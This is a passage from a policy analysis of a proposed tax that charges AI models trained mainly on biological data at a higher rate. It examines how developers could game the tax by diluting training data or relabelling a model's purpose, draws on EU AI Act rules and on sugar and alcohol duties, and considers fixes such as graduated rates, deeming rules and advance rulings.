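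These proofs take a great deal of computing. According to the survey, proofs of training are still early prototypes, and Liu and Sharma think they are usually too slow to be practical. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls training small adapters the natural place to start, because most of the model stays fixed. Proofs for adapters would at least cover one of the cheapest ways to add biology to a general model.

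Even a perfect record would not stop lawful dilution, since a developer that actually added the text would pass every check. Someone also has to decide which of the recorded data is biological. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that an auditor can work from a random sample, which keeps the amount of reading manageable. With 10,000 randomly chosen tokens, the estimated biological share would usually be within one percentage point of the true figure, provided the auditor could label each token correctly from its context.

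An AI system could label the data inside a sealed computer and release only the final percentage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for sensitive data in general, rates its feasibility as medium, and estimates that it would take one to four years. It warns that the AI would have to be harder to manipulate than current models. A developer could plant passages in its training data to mislead the system. The law would also have to state whether a protein written in chemical notation counts as biology before the system could label it.

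## Relabelling a model's purpose or domain

An auditor with a complete training record can count how much of the data is biological, but there is no equivalent record of a model's purpose. The training data is fixed once training ends, while the purpose depends on how people use the model afterwards, and the same model can summarise contracts and suggest changes to a protein. The developer also writes the description of the model's purpose, and changing it costs almost nothing, whereas diluting the training data means paying for extra training.

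The closest evidence on sorting AI by purpose comes from regulation. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes stricter rules on AI with certain purposes. A company that avoids those rules saves money, much as it would by getting into a lower tax category.

### Purpose in the AI Act

The EU AI Act distinguishes models, which are trained programs, from systems, which are products that people can use and are often built on a model. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that needs an outside safety check, such as some medical devices, or a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk because its use appears on a list. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the list covers areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, insurance pricing, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The list does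 not include the design of proteins or microbes, so although the Act shows how a government might sort AI by purpose, it has no ready-made category for dangerous biology.

A system's category depends on its "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, advertising, sales materials and technical documents. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. Misuse by customers falls outside the intended purpose, even when the provider could have foreseen it.

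A provider could exploit this definition by describing a risky product in very general terms. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Commission will treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples and advertising promote the banned uses. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* warns providers that such contract terms won't protect them unless something substantive backs them up. The guidelines are only a draft, and even a final version would not bind a court.

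Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), argues that the user determines the purpose of a product such as ChatGPT, and may take on a provider's obligations by putting it to a high-risk use. A regulator can hold both the provider and the user responsible. A tax office would have to decide which one owed the tax, and if it chose the user, the tax would become an end-use rate like the American tariff on chips.

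### Providers' own assessments

A provider can also conclude that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the list. The Act allows this if the system poses no significant risk and does only limited work, such as performing a narrow procedural task or preparing for someone else's assessment. A program that puts job applications into a standard format might qualify, but one that ranks the applicants would not, because the exception never covers systems that profile people.

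The provider makes this assessment itself and registers the system in an EU database. Regulators can ask to see the reasoning, but nobody has to approve it in advance. A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that a company with 50 employees would spend between €216,000 and €319,000 in the first year to meet the rules for one high-risk product. A provider with a borderline product therefore has an incentive to decide that the product qualifies for the exception.

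We do not know how providers will use this freedom, because the high-risk rules do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The amendments kept the self-assessment and simplified registration, but a provider must still document its reasoning before it sells the system.

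The amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component. The provider determines whether its software has a safety function, and software that only improves convenience or efficiency does not count. The maker of a program that controls lifts could therefore gain by describing it as a way to shorten waiting times. But software still counts as a safety component, whatever its stated purpose, if its failure would endanger people's health and safety, which an inspector can investigate without relying on the maker's description.

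A new ban on AI that produces child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, depends even less on a system's stated purpose. It covers systems intended for this use and any system without reasonable safeguards whose design, training or abilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result. The maker of a "photo editor" that readily makes people in photos appear naked cannot avoid the ban by leaving that ability out of the description.

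### How often the category is unclear

Even people with no reason to cheat find the categories difficult. In *AI Act* (2023), appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 systems using drafts of the Act. The count comes from the *Risk Classification Database* (2024) of its sister organisation, the appliedAI Institute for Europe, which has since published *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a larger study of German startups.

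| | 106 business systems (2023) | 628 startups (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 18% | 23% |
| Not high-risk | 42% | 66% |
| Unclear | 40% | 11% |

The fall from 40% to 11% does not show that the law became much clearer. The first study used drafts and covered mostly industrial systems, some of them poorly documented. The second used the final Act but classified each startup by its riskiest product. A startup with one plainly high-risk product and three unclear ones would presumably count as high-risk, which would hide the unclear ones. Neither study accounted for the exception for limited work, which would have added doubtful cases.

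The institute also concludes that high-risk AI is more common than the Commission expected in 2021, when it estimated that 5–15% of applications would be high-risk. But the startups had about four uses each. If each use independently had a 7% chance of being high-risk, about a quarter of startups would have at least one high-risk use. Uses within a startup probably resemble one another, so the true share of high-risk uses is likely to be above 7%, but the study does not refute the Commission's estimate.

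In the startup study's examples, software that predicts when machines will need repair may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk in a wind turbine, which is critical infrastructure. A program that plans staff shifts may be low-risk if it uses expected customer numbers but high-risk if it uses individual employees' characteristics. The institute doubts the Act's assumption that each use has a single intended purpose, because startups often sell the same technology to several industries.

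Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, tested an online questionnaire for classifying AI systems with employees of a very large company. They watched 11 employees apply it to their own projects and recorded how 67 others used it alone. The employees had trouble with the legal definitions and with working out what the Act covers, and explanations and examples helped. The study focused on where people struggled, so it does not give an error rate that a tax office could use.

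### The test for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

The European Commission decided that it could not list every ability that makes a model general, so its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use two measurable signs. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (including speech and computer code) or turn text into images or video. An earlier draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it after deciding that the smaller models among its examples were non-commercial research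 projects that did not represent the models the Act should cover.

A model can pass both the output and compute tests and still not be general-purpose. The guidelines give the example of a speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP. It generates text and is well above the compute threshold, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. Models for playing chess or simulating the weather fail the output test, and they are also too narrow to be general-purpose. A model that fails one of the tests is still general-purpose if it has an unusually wide range of abilities.

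A biology model that only predicts protein sequences would probably fall outside the rules for the same reason as the weather model, though none of the Commission's examples is a biology model. Its developer therefore has a reason to call it narrow in the EU, but would have a reason to call it general under the illustrative schedule. Both descriptions could be honest if the two laws defined "general" differently, though a tax office that obtained the EU description could ask the developer to explain the discrepancy.

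Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original was trained with 10^26 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is over fifty times the compute used to train xTrimoPGLM-100B, the large protein model in Epoch AI's survey. A company could therefore train a large general model extensively on biological data without becoming the provider of a new one.

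The one-third rule keeps small businesses from taking on a large developer's paperwork every time they adjust a model. It would work poorly for a tax on dangerous biological capabilities, because the amount of added training is a weak indicator of how much capability it adds.

### A purpose test under the illustrative schedule

The illustrative schedule sorts models by their training data. Suppose a government instead sorted them by purpose, and taxed models intended for work on biological sequences at 30% and all others at 1%. Everything that follows about such a tax is inference.

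A developer could sell a protein model as a general research assistant and claim the low rate. The Commission's rule on broad descriptions would prevent this, since a research assistant that can design proteins will foreseeably be used to do so. But many general chatbots can also help with biology. For one that cost $100 million to train, the same rule would raise the tax from $1 million to $30 million, unless its developer excluded biological uses in all its documents. Most developers would presumably add the exclusion, and the tax would then depend partly on how carefully their lawyers drafted it.

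Another developer might publish a model with no stated purpose. The EU definition works badly here because it relies on what the provider has written. A tax law could charge the high rate whenever a developer gives no purpose. This would cost hobbyists little, since the tax on a model that cost $5,000 to train would be $1,500. But the rule would not stop a determined developer, who could add the words "for general use" and claim the low rate.

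Developers could also divide the work between companies. Suppose one company spends $100 million on a general model and then $2 million training it further to design proteins. If the high rate applies to the whole cost, the company owes $30.6 million. If a separate company does the second stage and each is taxed only on its own costs, the first owes $1 million and the second owes $600,000. The split saves $29 million in tax and produces the same model.

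A government could treat companies under common ownership as one taxpayer. The EU did something similar for supervision in 2026, when it extended the AI Office's authority to systems and models made by different companies in the same group. A common-ownership rule would not help if the two companies were independent. Charging the second company 30% of the full $102 million would end its project, and it might not know what the first had spent.

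Under the AI Act, a company that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose becomes the provider. The original provider no longer counts as one, and it does not have to hand over its documents if it clearly specified that the system should not be changed in this way. This is fair to the original provider when a customer really did change the purpose. But under a tax with the same rule, every developer of a general model would have reason to forbid biological uses in writing, even if it expected customers to ignore the ban.

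### One model, two names

A developer could also sell the same model under two names, describing one as a biology tool and the other as an office assistant. Innovative Bites does something like this by selling mini marshmallows both as snacks and for baking. A tax office could compare the two files and treat them as one model if they were identical. The developer could respond by training one copy for a few extra minutes, which would change the file without noticeably changing what the model can do. The law would then need a test of whether two models were essentially the same, and companies would argue over that test as they argue over what counts as a cake.

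Developers can have legitimate reasons to offer one model as two products. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes this arrangement, which exists for safety reasons unrelated to tax.

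Under the schedule as originally written, both would almost certainly owe 1%, because a general model's training data is mostly not biological. There would also be only one training cost to tax, however many names the model had.

A purpose test gives a less certain answer. Fable would owe 1% as a general product. Mythos might owe 30% because Anthropic offers it to biomedical researchers, although Anthropic could reply that Mythos is also for cybersecurity. The tax office would have to divide one training cost between the two products. Suppose training cost $1 billion, an invented figure, and Mythos brought in 2% of the revenue. If the tax office divided the cost by revenue, the total tax would be $15.8 million. If it applied the 30% rate to the whole cost because one version served biomedical researchers, the tax would be $300 million.

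A test based on abilities and safeguards, like the one in the EU's new ban, would probably give Fable the low rate. The result for Mythos would depend on whether vetting users counted as a safeguard. This test suits the two products better because they differ in who can use the model's more dangerous abilities.

The purpose test could also increase the risk. A company facing the $300 million bill could withdraw its restricted version, loosen the safeguards on the general one, and sell that to everyone as an all-purpose assistant. It would owe $10 million, and far more people would have access to the abilities that worried the government.

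### Taxing companies by what they advertise

Faivre and Cen regard most definitions and thresholds for AI as brittle because companies will game them or the technology will outgrow them. They ask whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model is a developer, and whether the answer changes if the company does no training and relies on clever prompts. They expect companies to rename systems or make small design changes that preserve most of what the systems do. A tax on AI companies could also lead firms to split into specialised businesses. Faivre and Cen have no data on AI companies, but the sales figures for pipe tobacco and the Chinese research accounts make their prediction plausible.

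One possible remedy is to tax something easy to observe, such as profits or a data centre's electricity use. This avoids arguments about what counts as AI. It would not help a government that wanted to tax biology models more, because a data centre's electricity use doesn't show whether it is running a biology model or some other kind.

Faivre and Cen's other remedy is to tax companies according to how they market themselves. If a company advertises an AI product, for example, the government could tax all its data-centre activity. Many companies want customers to think of them as AI companies, so avoiding the tax would mean giving up a label that helps them sell. Faivre and Cen add that this would discourage companies from exaggerating how much AI they use.

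They propose this for separating AI from other activity, but a government could try the same approach with domains. A company that advertised a model for designing proteins would owe 30%, even if its tax return put the model in another domain. For a model that cost $10 million to train, dropping the biology label would save $2.9 million in tax, so the company would keep the label only if dropping it would reduce profit by more than that. This threshold is 14.5% of the profit if the company expected to make $20 million from the model, and 58% if it expected $5 million. The remedy therefore works best for commercially successful models whose buyers need to know that they are for biology.

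The German startup study gives a rough idea of how much a tax office could learn from advertising. It classified companies from their websites and product materials and could not place 11% of them, even though they had no tax reason to be vague. A company with millions at stake would make its website less informative. If its only likely customers were a dozen drug companies, its sales staff could explain the product in person. The tax office would then need contracts and sales presentations, which the company could word just as carefully.

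Marketing claims are also an imperfect guide to danger. A homework helper for biology students would advertise its subject and might owe the high rate, although it could do little harm. A law that relies on these claims should not count published safety reports among them, because a developer would then have a financial reason to leave out a finding that its model was unusually good at biology.

The remedy is much weaker for models that developers give away, as they do with most of the biology models Epoch AI surveyed. A developer loses no sales by changing the description of a free model. University researchers may still describe their work accurately because they want other scientists to find and cite it. But a company that cared more about the tax could publish the model under a neutral name and leave users to discover and discuss what it does.

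The remedy relies on what a developer claims when marketing a model, so it doesn't work for models used privately. A drug company that trains a $10 million protein model for its own chemists makes no such claims. With no other evidence, the tax office would charge the company $100,000.

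## What mislabelling does to a tax meant to price risk

A drug company that gets the low rate on its $10 million protein model saves $2.9 million. If the tax existed only to raise revenue, the government could recover the money by raising rates. Society would lose the effort spent on avoidance and bear any damage from the higher rates. A corrective tax loses the same revenue, but it also taxes a dangerous model too little.

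Suppose a competitor spends $10 million on a safer protein model and labels it correctly. With tax, the safer model costs $13 million and the dangerous one $10.1 million. Without the tax they would have cost the same, so the tax makes the dangerous model cheaper. American smokers apparently responded similarly to cheap "pipe" tobacco after 2009.

Buyers can gain from this kind of gaming. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, studied carmakers that gamed the carbon emission ratings of cars in the EU. In most of their simulations, the carmakers' savings lowered prices enough to leave buyers better off, even those who had believed the ratings. But the emissions affect everyone. Customers who got a mislabelled AI model at a lower price would likewise gain at the expense of whoever bore the risk.

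### Measuring how well the categories fit

A tax with two categories can at best charge each product the average harm in its category, where an ideal corrective tax would charge each for its own harm. Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2020), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, found a simple way to calculate how much of the ideal tax's benefit survives. It uses R-squared, a standard statistic that here measures how much of the variation in harm between products the tax categories explain. If hⱼ is the harm done by product *j*, tⱼ is the tax on it and h̄ is the average harm, then

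R² = 1 − Σ(hⱼ − tⱼ)² / Σ(hⱼ − h̄)²

An R² of 1 means that all products within each category do the same harm, and 0 means that the categories contain no information about harm. Under certain conditions, R² is also the share of the possible welfare gain that the tax achieves. The possible gain is how much the ideal tax would improve welfare compared with a single rate set at the average harm.

The gaps between harm and tax are squared because doubling a gap quadruples the loss. When the tax on a product is too low, doubling the gap doubles both the number of extra purchases and the average loss on each one.

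Jacobsen and colleagues applied the method to American fuel-economy rules, which in effect tax a car according to the fuel it uses per mile. Some models last much longer than others and so burn more petrol over their lifetimes. Fuel use per mile explains only 29% of the variation in lifetime emissions between models, so the rules achieve roughly that share of the possible gain. The rules also relied on a flawed test procedure from 1978, but this hardly matters because the old ratings explain more than 97% of the variation in newer, more accurate ones.

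The result holds under these conditions:

- The market is competitive, and the harm is the only thing wrong with it.
- Each unit of a product does a fixed amount of harm, whatever the tax.
- Demand and supply respond in a straight line to price over the relevant range.
- Errors in the tax are unrelated to how strongly buyers respond to a product's price.
- Products that are closer substitutes do not tend to have more similar errors.
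- Nobody introduces, withdraws or redesigns a product.

Some departures from these conditions have a predictable effect. For example, if buyers mostly switch between products in the same category, R² overstates what the tax achieves.

### Four invented models

Suppose four AI models each cost $10 million to train, and their developers respond equally to a tax. The two biological models do harm worth 50% and 10% of their training cost, and the two general models 2% and 0%. These invented numbers make the illustrative rates of 30% and 1% equal to the average harm in each category, so the schedule starts out as good as a tax with these two categories can be.

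The last column of the table assumes that each percentage point of tax cuts spending on a model by $50,000.

| Tax | Sum of squared gaps | Loss compared with the ideal tax |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 1%, correct labels | 802 | $0.20 million |
| Single rate of 15.5% | 1,643 | $0.41 million |
| No tax | 2,604 | $0.65 million |
| 30% and 1%, most harmful model relabelled as general | 2,803 | $0.70 million |
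| The same labels, with rates reset to 10% and 17.3% | 1,603 | $0.40 million |
| 30% and 1%, milder biological model relabelled | 483 | $0.12 million |
| 30% and 1%, both relabelled | 2,484 | $0.62 million |

With correct labels, the categories explain 51% of the variation in harm (1 − 802/1,643). If the developer of the most harmful model gets it relabelled as general, the tax becomes worse than no tax. The 1% rate charges for almost none of that model's harm, while the developer of the milder biological model still pays three times the harm that model causes.

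The government could reset each rate to the new average in its category. The loss would fall, but the categories would explain only about 2% of the variation, so the tax would do barely better than a single rate. The rate on biological models would also be lower than the rate on general ones, because only the milder model would now be labelled "biological".

Relabelling can sometimes bring the tax closer to the harm. If only the milder biological model were relabelled, its rate would fall from 30% to 1%, which is closer to the 10% harm it does. The result depends on which developer relabels, but both would save the same $2.9 million, and the cost of diluting training data doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is. Developers who care little about danger may be more willing to stretch a label, which would make the worse outcome more likely, but there is no evidence on this for AI.

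Jacobsen and colleagues treat the trait that determines the tax as fixed. But a developer can choose a different label without changing the model, whereas drinks makers had to remove sugar to avoid Britain's levy. An R² calculated from today's models would therefore describe the tax only until developers responded to it.

The example also gives every model equal weight, though models differ in size and in how much the tax affects whether they are trained. If a developer would train its model whatever the tax, mislabelling it loses revenue but changes little else. Suppose also that a general model costs $1 billion and does harm worth 5% of that. A 1% tax is only four points too low, but it applies to a hundred times as much spending as the tax on the mislabelled protein model. The resulting loss is about two-thirds as large, so modest risks in very large general models could matter as much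 as severe ones in small biological models.

### How well domain predicts danger

The research institute RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 leading AI tools for biology. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 as being of high concern and 15 as needing case-by-case follow-up. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that the other 29 needed no immediate action. The team picked the 57 from 1,131 tools partly for their advanced abilities, so the share of worrying tools in the whole field is probably lower. Some of the 57 plan or automate experiments and so would not meet the schedule's definition. But a 30% rate on biology would still hit many tools that experts consider low-risk.

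The 1% category would include models that their own developers consider dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a general-purpose model released in September, treats it as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known biological or chemical weapons. The company calls this a cautious judgement. It also concluded that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

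Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, had already argued that general models could guide a motivated user. In an experiment reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with access to general chatbots were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The chatbots alone often did better than the novices using them.

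Success in on-screen tests may not carry over to a laboratory, where much of the skill is practical. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) notes that few researchers have tested whether high scores translate into better laboratory work. General models clearly contain a lot of biological knowledge, but how much real-world harm this adds is much less certain.

Even within one general model, a query's subject is a crude guide to its risk. Claude Fable 5 used to switch to a less capable model after many biology queries. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that an update in August cut these switches by about 85% in testing, mainly to avoid interrupting harmless questions such as what a lab result means. A company has commercial reasons to interrupt its customers less, so the figure doesn't measure how many of the queries were safe.

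A biology category also misses other dangers. GPT-6 Astra would presumably pay 1% because it is a general model, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates it "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

### The case for treating biological tools differently

General models mainly make existing knowledge easier to use. Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that some specialised tools could pose greater risks because they could advance the scientific frontier. Zakaria makes a similar point, citing researchers who used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria and then made working viruses from them. If a few such tools could make a pandemic much worse, average harm might be far higher in biology even though most biological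 tools are harmless. The invented example is consistent with this, since its categories explain half the variation in harm even though one biological model does five times the harm of the other.

How close the tools are to that is disputed. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), from the US National Academies, found that the tools had limited ability to model how pathogens cause disease.

The danger may also come from using both kinds of model together. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that a general model able to operate biological tools could give non-experts access to them and help experts do more. Each model might seem less dangerous when tested alone. This conflicts with the condition that each product does a fixed amount of harm, because the harm from a protein tool would depend on which general models could run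 it. A tax office would have no obvious way to divide that harm between the two developers.

Harm also depends on how widely a model spreads, which training cost does not measure. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that 61.5% of the potentially dangerous tools in one assessment were fully open source. Anyone can copy such a tool, but the schedule would tax its training only once.

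### Ratings in place of outcomes

Jacobsen and colleagues could estimate cars' lifetime emissions from mileage records. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. A model that has caused no disaster may still carry a serious risk of one, so a government cannot run the regression on observed harm. It would have to use expert ratings instead.

Experts disagreed widely when Anthropic asked them to rate, from 0 to 4, how much help Mythos 5.1 would give with weapons. Two chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic also makes the final judgement about its own models, and MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges it to commission independent assessments. The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the next version also falls short of the threshold for new weapons, but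 complains that the company doesn't state what score would have crossed it.

RAND's ratings rank its three groups of tools but don't measure how much harm each group does. If a government treated the groups as doing harm worth 0%, 10% and 50% of training cost, the average across the 57 tools would be 14%. If it put the top group at 500% instead, the average would be 117%. The ratings don't show which of these figures is closer to the truth.

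Random errors in the ratings would make the categories seem to track risk less well than they do. If a quarter of the variation in ratings were noise and the measured R² were 0.30, the true figure would be 0.40. But experts' errors may not be random. If they rate a model as more dangerous partly because it is labelled "biology", their ratings will match the tax categories too closely, and R² will overstate how much of its purpose the tax achieves.

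## Definitions and rate schedules that are harder to game

Experts may never agree on how much risk a particular model adds, but a legislature still decides how the tax rises with whatever it measures, who must supply the evidence, and what the penalty is for a false claim. Older taxes offer precedents for each of these choices. No government has applied them to a tax on AI domains, so the AI versions below are inferences.

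### Taxing sugar by the gram

South Africa's Health Promotion Levy, which began in April 2018, rises gradually with a drink's sugar content. The first 4g of sugar per 100ml are untaxed, and since 2019 each further gram has been taxed at 2.21 South African cents. A litre of a drink with 10g per 100ml therefore owes R1.33, and cutting the sugar to 9g per 100ml saves 22 cents. Britain's levy rewards only cuts that cross one of its thresholds, whereas in South Africa removing the last tenth of a gram above the threshold saves just 2 cents a litre, so producers gain little from a token change. *Taxed and untaxed beverage intake by South African young adults* calls this design potentially stronger than Britain's because every extra gram adds tax.

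The levy still exempts pure fruit juice, however sweet, and producers that use less than 500kg of sugar a year. *What South Africa's sugar tax achieved* (Cejka, Piek and Waseem, 2026) uses manufacturers' and importers' tax returns to measure the levy's effect. Sugar in taxed drinks fell by about 33% within two years, but sugar in untaxed drinks rose by about 15%, so the total fell by only about 15%. Those figures imply that the increase in untaxed drinks offset just over a quarter of the reduction in taxed ones.

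Much of that may be the levy working as intended, because the untaxed group includes drinks that makers reformulated to get below the threshold. Cutting a drink from 10g to 4g takes 10g out of the taxed total and adds 4g to the untaxed total, even though the maker hasn't gamed the levy.

Stacey, Edoka and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in beverage purchases following the announcement and implementation of South Africa's Health Promotion Levy*, kept such drinks in the taxable group. In purchase records from about 3,000 households a year, sugar from taxable drinks fell from 16.3g to 10.6g per person per day, and purchases of other drinks did not rise significantly above their earlier trend. Their data ends a year after the levy began, so it would not show a later move to juice. They warn against judging the South African and British designs by comparing results, because incomes and drinking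 habits differ so much between the two countries.

### Alcohol duty by strength

Britain went part of the way in August 2023, when it began charging every type of drink by its alcohol content. At the original rates, a litre of packaged drink owed:

| Strength | Still cider | Beer | Wine, or spirits with a mixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 32p | 32p | 32p |
| 3.5% | 34p | 74p | 87p |
| 5% | 48p | £1.05 | £1.24 |
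| 8.4% | 81p | £1.76 | £2.08 |
| 8.5% | £2.42 | £2.42 | £2.42 |

The government removed the old categories at the top and bottom of this range but kept them in the middle, where most beer and cider is. It also kept or added reliefs that need their own boundaries. Drinks below 8.5% get a lower rate if they are sold on draught from containers of at least 20 litres. Small producers get a discount, though this one tapers off as they grow.

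The new 3.5% threshold was close to the strength of some very popular lagers. Carlsberg cut its Danish Pilsner from 3.8% to 3.4%, and other brewers made similar changes. The cut removed about a tenth of the alcohol and reduced the duty from 80p a litre to 32p. If beer at 3.4% had been taxed at the same rate per unit of alcohol as beer at 3.8%, the cut would have saved only 8p a litre.

A gradual rate also requires more measurement. The strength of wine varies with the weather, and for the first 18 months the government treated all wine between 11.5% and 14.5% as 12.5%. Since February 2025 the duty has changed with every tenth of a percentage point, so importers face about 30 possible charges instead of one. South Africa avoids this problem by taxing wine by volume, though it taxes beer and spirits by alcohol content. *Alcohol and SSB excise tax in South Africa* (Vellios, 2026) points out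 that winemakers there have no tax reason to reduce alcohol, whereas beer and spirits producers have promoted lighter products.

Some public health researchers nevertheless want tax rates that jump at set alcohol strengths. In 2024 South Africa's National Treasury proposed replacing its single rate on the alcohol in beer with tiers. A report from the University of Cape Town (2025) objected that one tier, from 2% to 9%, was too wide to make many brewers change their recipes. Polity's *How alcohol excise tax can reduce harm* (2026) sets out an alternative with thresholds at 3.5% and 4.5%, to encourage brewers to weaken beers that are now at 4% and at 5–5.5%. A jump just below a popular product's strength can achieve more than a gradual increase if brewers can only get below the threshold by removing alcohol. A jump would be a poor choice if producers could cheaply change the taxed trait without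 reducing harm.

### A gradual rate for AI

The illustrative schedule could lose its jump in a similar way. Suppose the rate rose in proportion to the biological share of the training mix, counted in tokens, from 1% for a model with no biological data to 30% for a model with nothing else. If C is the training cost and b is the biological share,

tax = (0.01 + 0.29b) × C = 0.01C + 0.29bC

Adding text doesn't change bC, the amount the developer spends on biological training, so dilution would never reduce the tax. A developer that spent $10 million training on DNA and then another $10 million on English text would owe $3.1 million instead of $3 million. This schedule also wouldn't require a definition of "primarily". A $100 million general model with 14% protein data would owe about $5.1 million, compared with $1 million under the original schedule.

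The formula works only if the law counts tokens. If the law counted bytes, a developer could pack four DNA letters into each byte and still save at most about $0.7 million through dilution, down from $2.3 million under the original schedule. The formula also undercharges when a developer cheaply adds biology training to a powerful model. A company that spent $2 million training an existing $100 million general model on proteins would owe $600,000 for that stage, however capable the resulting model was.

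Someone would still have to decide which data is biological, and the share of biological data is a crude measure of danger. It counts data on a virus that infects people the same as data on a harmless soil bacterium. Expert ratings could in principle replace this measure, but RAND's ratings only sort tools into three groups, and Anthropic's experts disagreed widely about a single model. Scores on biology tests are continuous, but nobody knows how to convert a score into expected harm. Firms would also have a reason to influence the tests if tax rates depended on the results. A sugar tax avoids these problems because chemists can agree on what a gram of sugar is.

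### A smaller gap between rates

If a jump in rates has to stay, the legislature can make it smaller. Cutting the high rate from 30% to 15% would reduce the reward for mislabelling a $10 million model from $2.9 million to $1.4 million. It would also halve the charge on correctly labelled dangerous models.

The four invented models used earlier to measure the cost of mislabelling show the trade-off. Their harms equal 50%, 10%, 2% and 0% of training cost, and the first two are biological.

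| High rate | Loss if all labels are correct | Loss if the most harmful model gets the 1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $0.20 million | $0.70 million |
| 15% | $0.31 million | $0.61 million |

If the chance of that one relabelling were the same at both rates, the lower rate would be better only when the chance exceeded about 55%. But a smaller reward should also make relabelling less likely, so the lower rate could be worthwhile even when the chance is somewhat below that. A government that can check labels well has little reason to give up the higher rate.

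### A high rate unless the seller proves otherwise

A South African drinks maker needs a test report from an accredited laboratory to pay tax on a drink's actual sugar content. Without one, the law treats the drink as containing 20g of sugar per 100ml, according to the South African Revenue Service's schedule *Health Promotion Levy* (2022). The tax is then R3.54 a litre. A report showing 10g cuts the tax by R2.21 a litre, and one showing 4g cuts it to zero.

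This deeming rule spares the tax office from testing every drink. It works because the test is cheap and the default is far above the sugar content of most soft drinks. The rule is weaker for concentrates, which the law taxes as mixed according to the maker's instructions, using the average if there are several versions. A maker could probably lower its tax by printing an extra-dilute serving suggestion.

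The AI version would charge every model 30% unless its developer proved that it qualified for 1%. Missing labels would raise the developer's tax, whereas under the original schedule they might lower it. The developer also has the training data, contracts and sales records, so it can produce proof more cheaply than a tax office can. For a $1 billion general model, proof would save the developer $290 million in tax, so the developer would supply it.

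Small developers would fare worse. If an independent audit cost $20,000, it would save money only for models that cost more than about $69,000 to train. A university group that spent $5,000 on a model of English poetry would do better to pay the $1,500 default tax than to buy the audit. Faivre and Cen argue that taxes are easier on small firms than most AI regulation, since all firms already file returns. Their argument is persuasive for a tax on something firms already record in their accounts, such as electricity, but proving a model's domain would be a new expense.

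A legislature could let developers skip the audit if they publish their full training data, since anyone could then check the data. It could also exempt the first $100,000 of every developer's training cost. Because every developer would get this allowance, the tax owed would not jump at $100,000, but developers would have a reason to divide a project among several companies. The allowance would also exempt cheap biology models, some of which might be the ones the tax was meant to reach.

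### Advance rulings

Customs law lets importers settle a product's category before much money is at stake. An importer, or an agent acting for one, describes the product in writing, often with samples or drawings, and asks customs which heading applies. In the United States, the answer binds customs officers at every port, as long as the goods match the description and the importer left out nothing important. The agency publishes its rulings, so other importers can see its reasoning. In the European Union, a ruling normally lasts three years and binds the importer as well as customs.

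To revoke a ruling that has been in force for at least 60 days, US Customs must publish its proposal and allow at least 30 days for comments. The change takes effect 60 days after the final notice. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on trade procedures, a country may revoke a ruling retroactively against the importer that asked for it only if the importer supplied incomplete, incorrect, false or misleading information.

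Sapporo's beer dispute shows the value of a written answer, since the company could not prove that an official had endorsed its reading of the law.

An AI developer could similarly submit its planned training mix before spending $10 million. The ruling would hold if the finished model's training record matched the plan. A ruling based on the model's purpose would be less secure, because customers could find new uses for the model within weeks. The tax office would need staff who understood the plans, and developers would have to trust them with trade secrets. A developer could also submit several slightly different plans to find exactly where the line was. That would do little harm if crossing the line required a real reduction in risk, but it would make dilution easier to plan.

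### Records, audits and penalties

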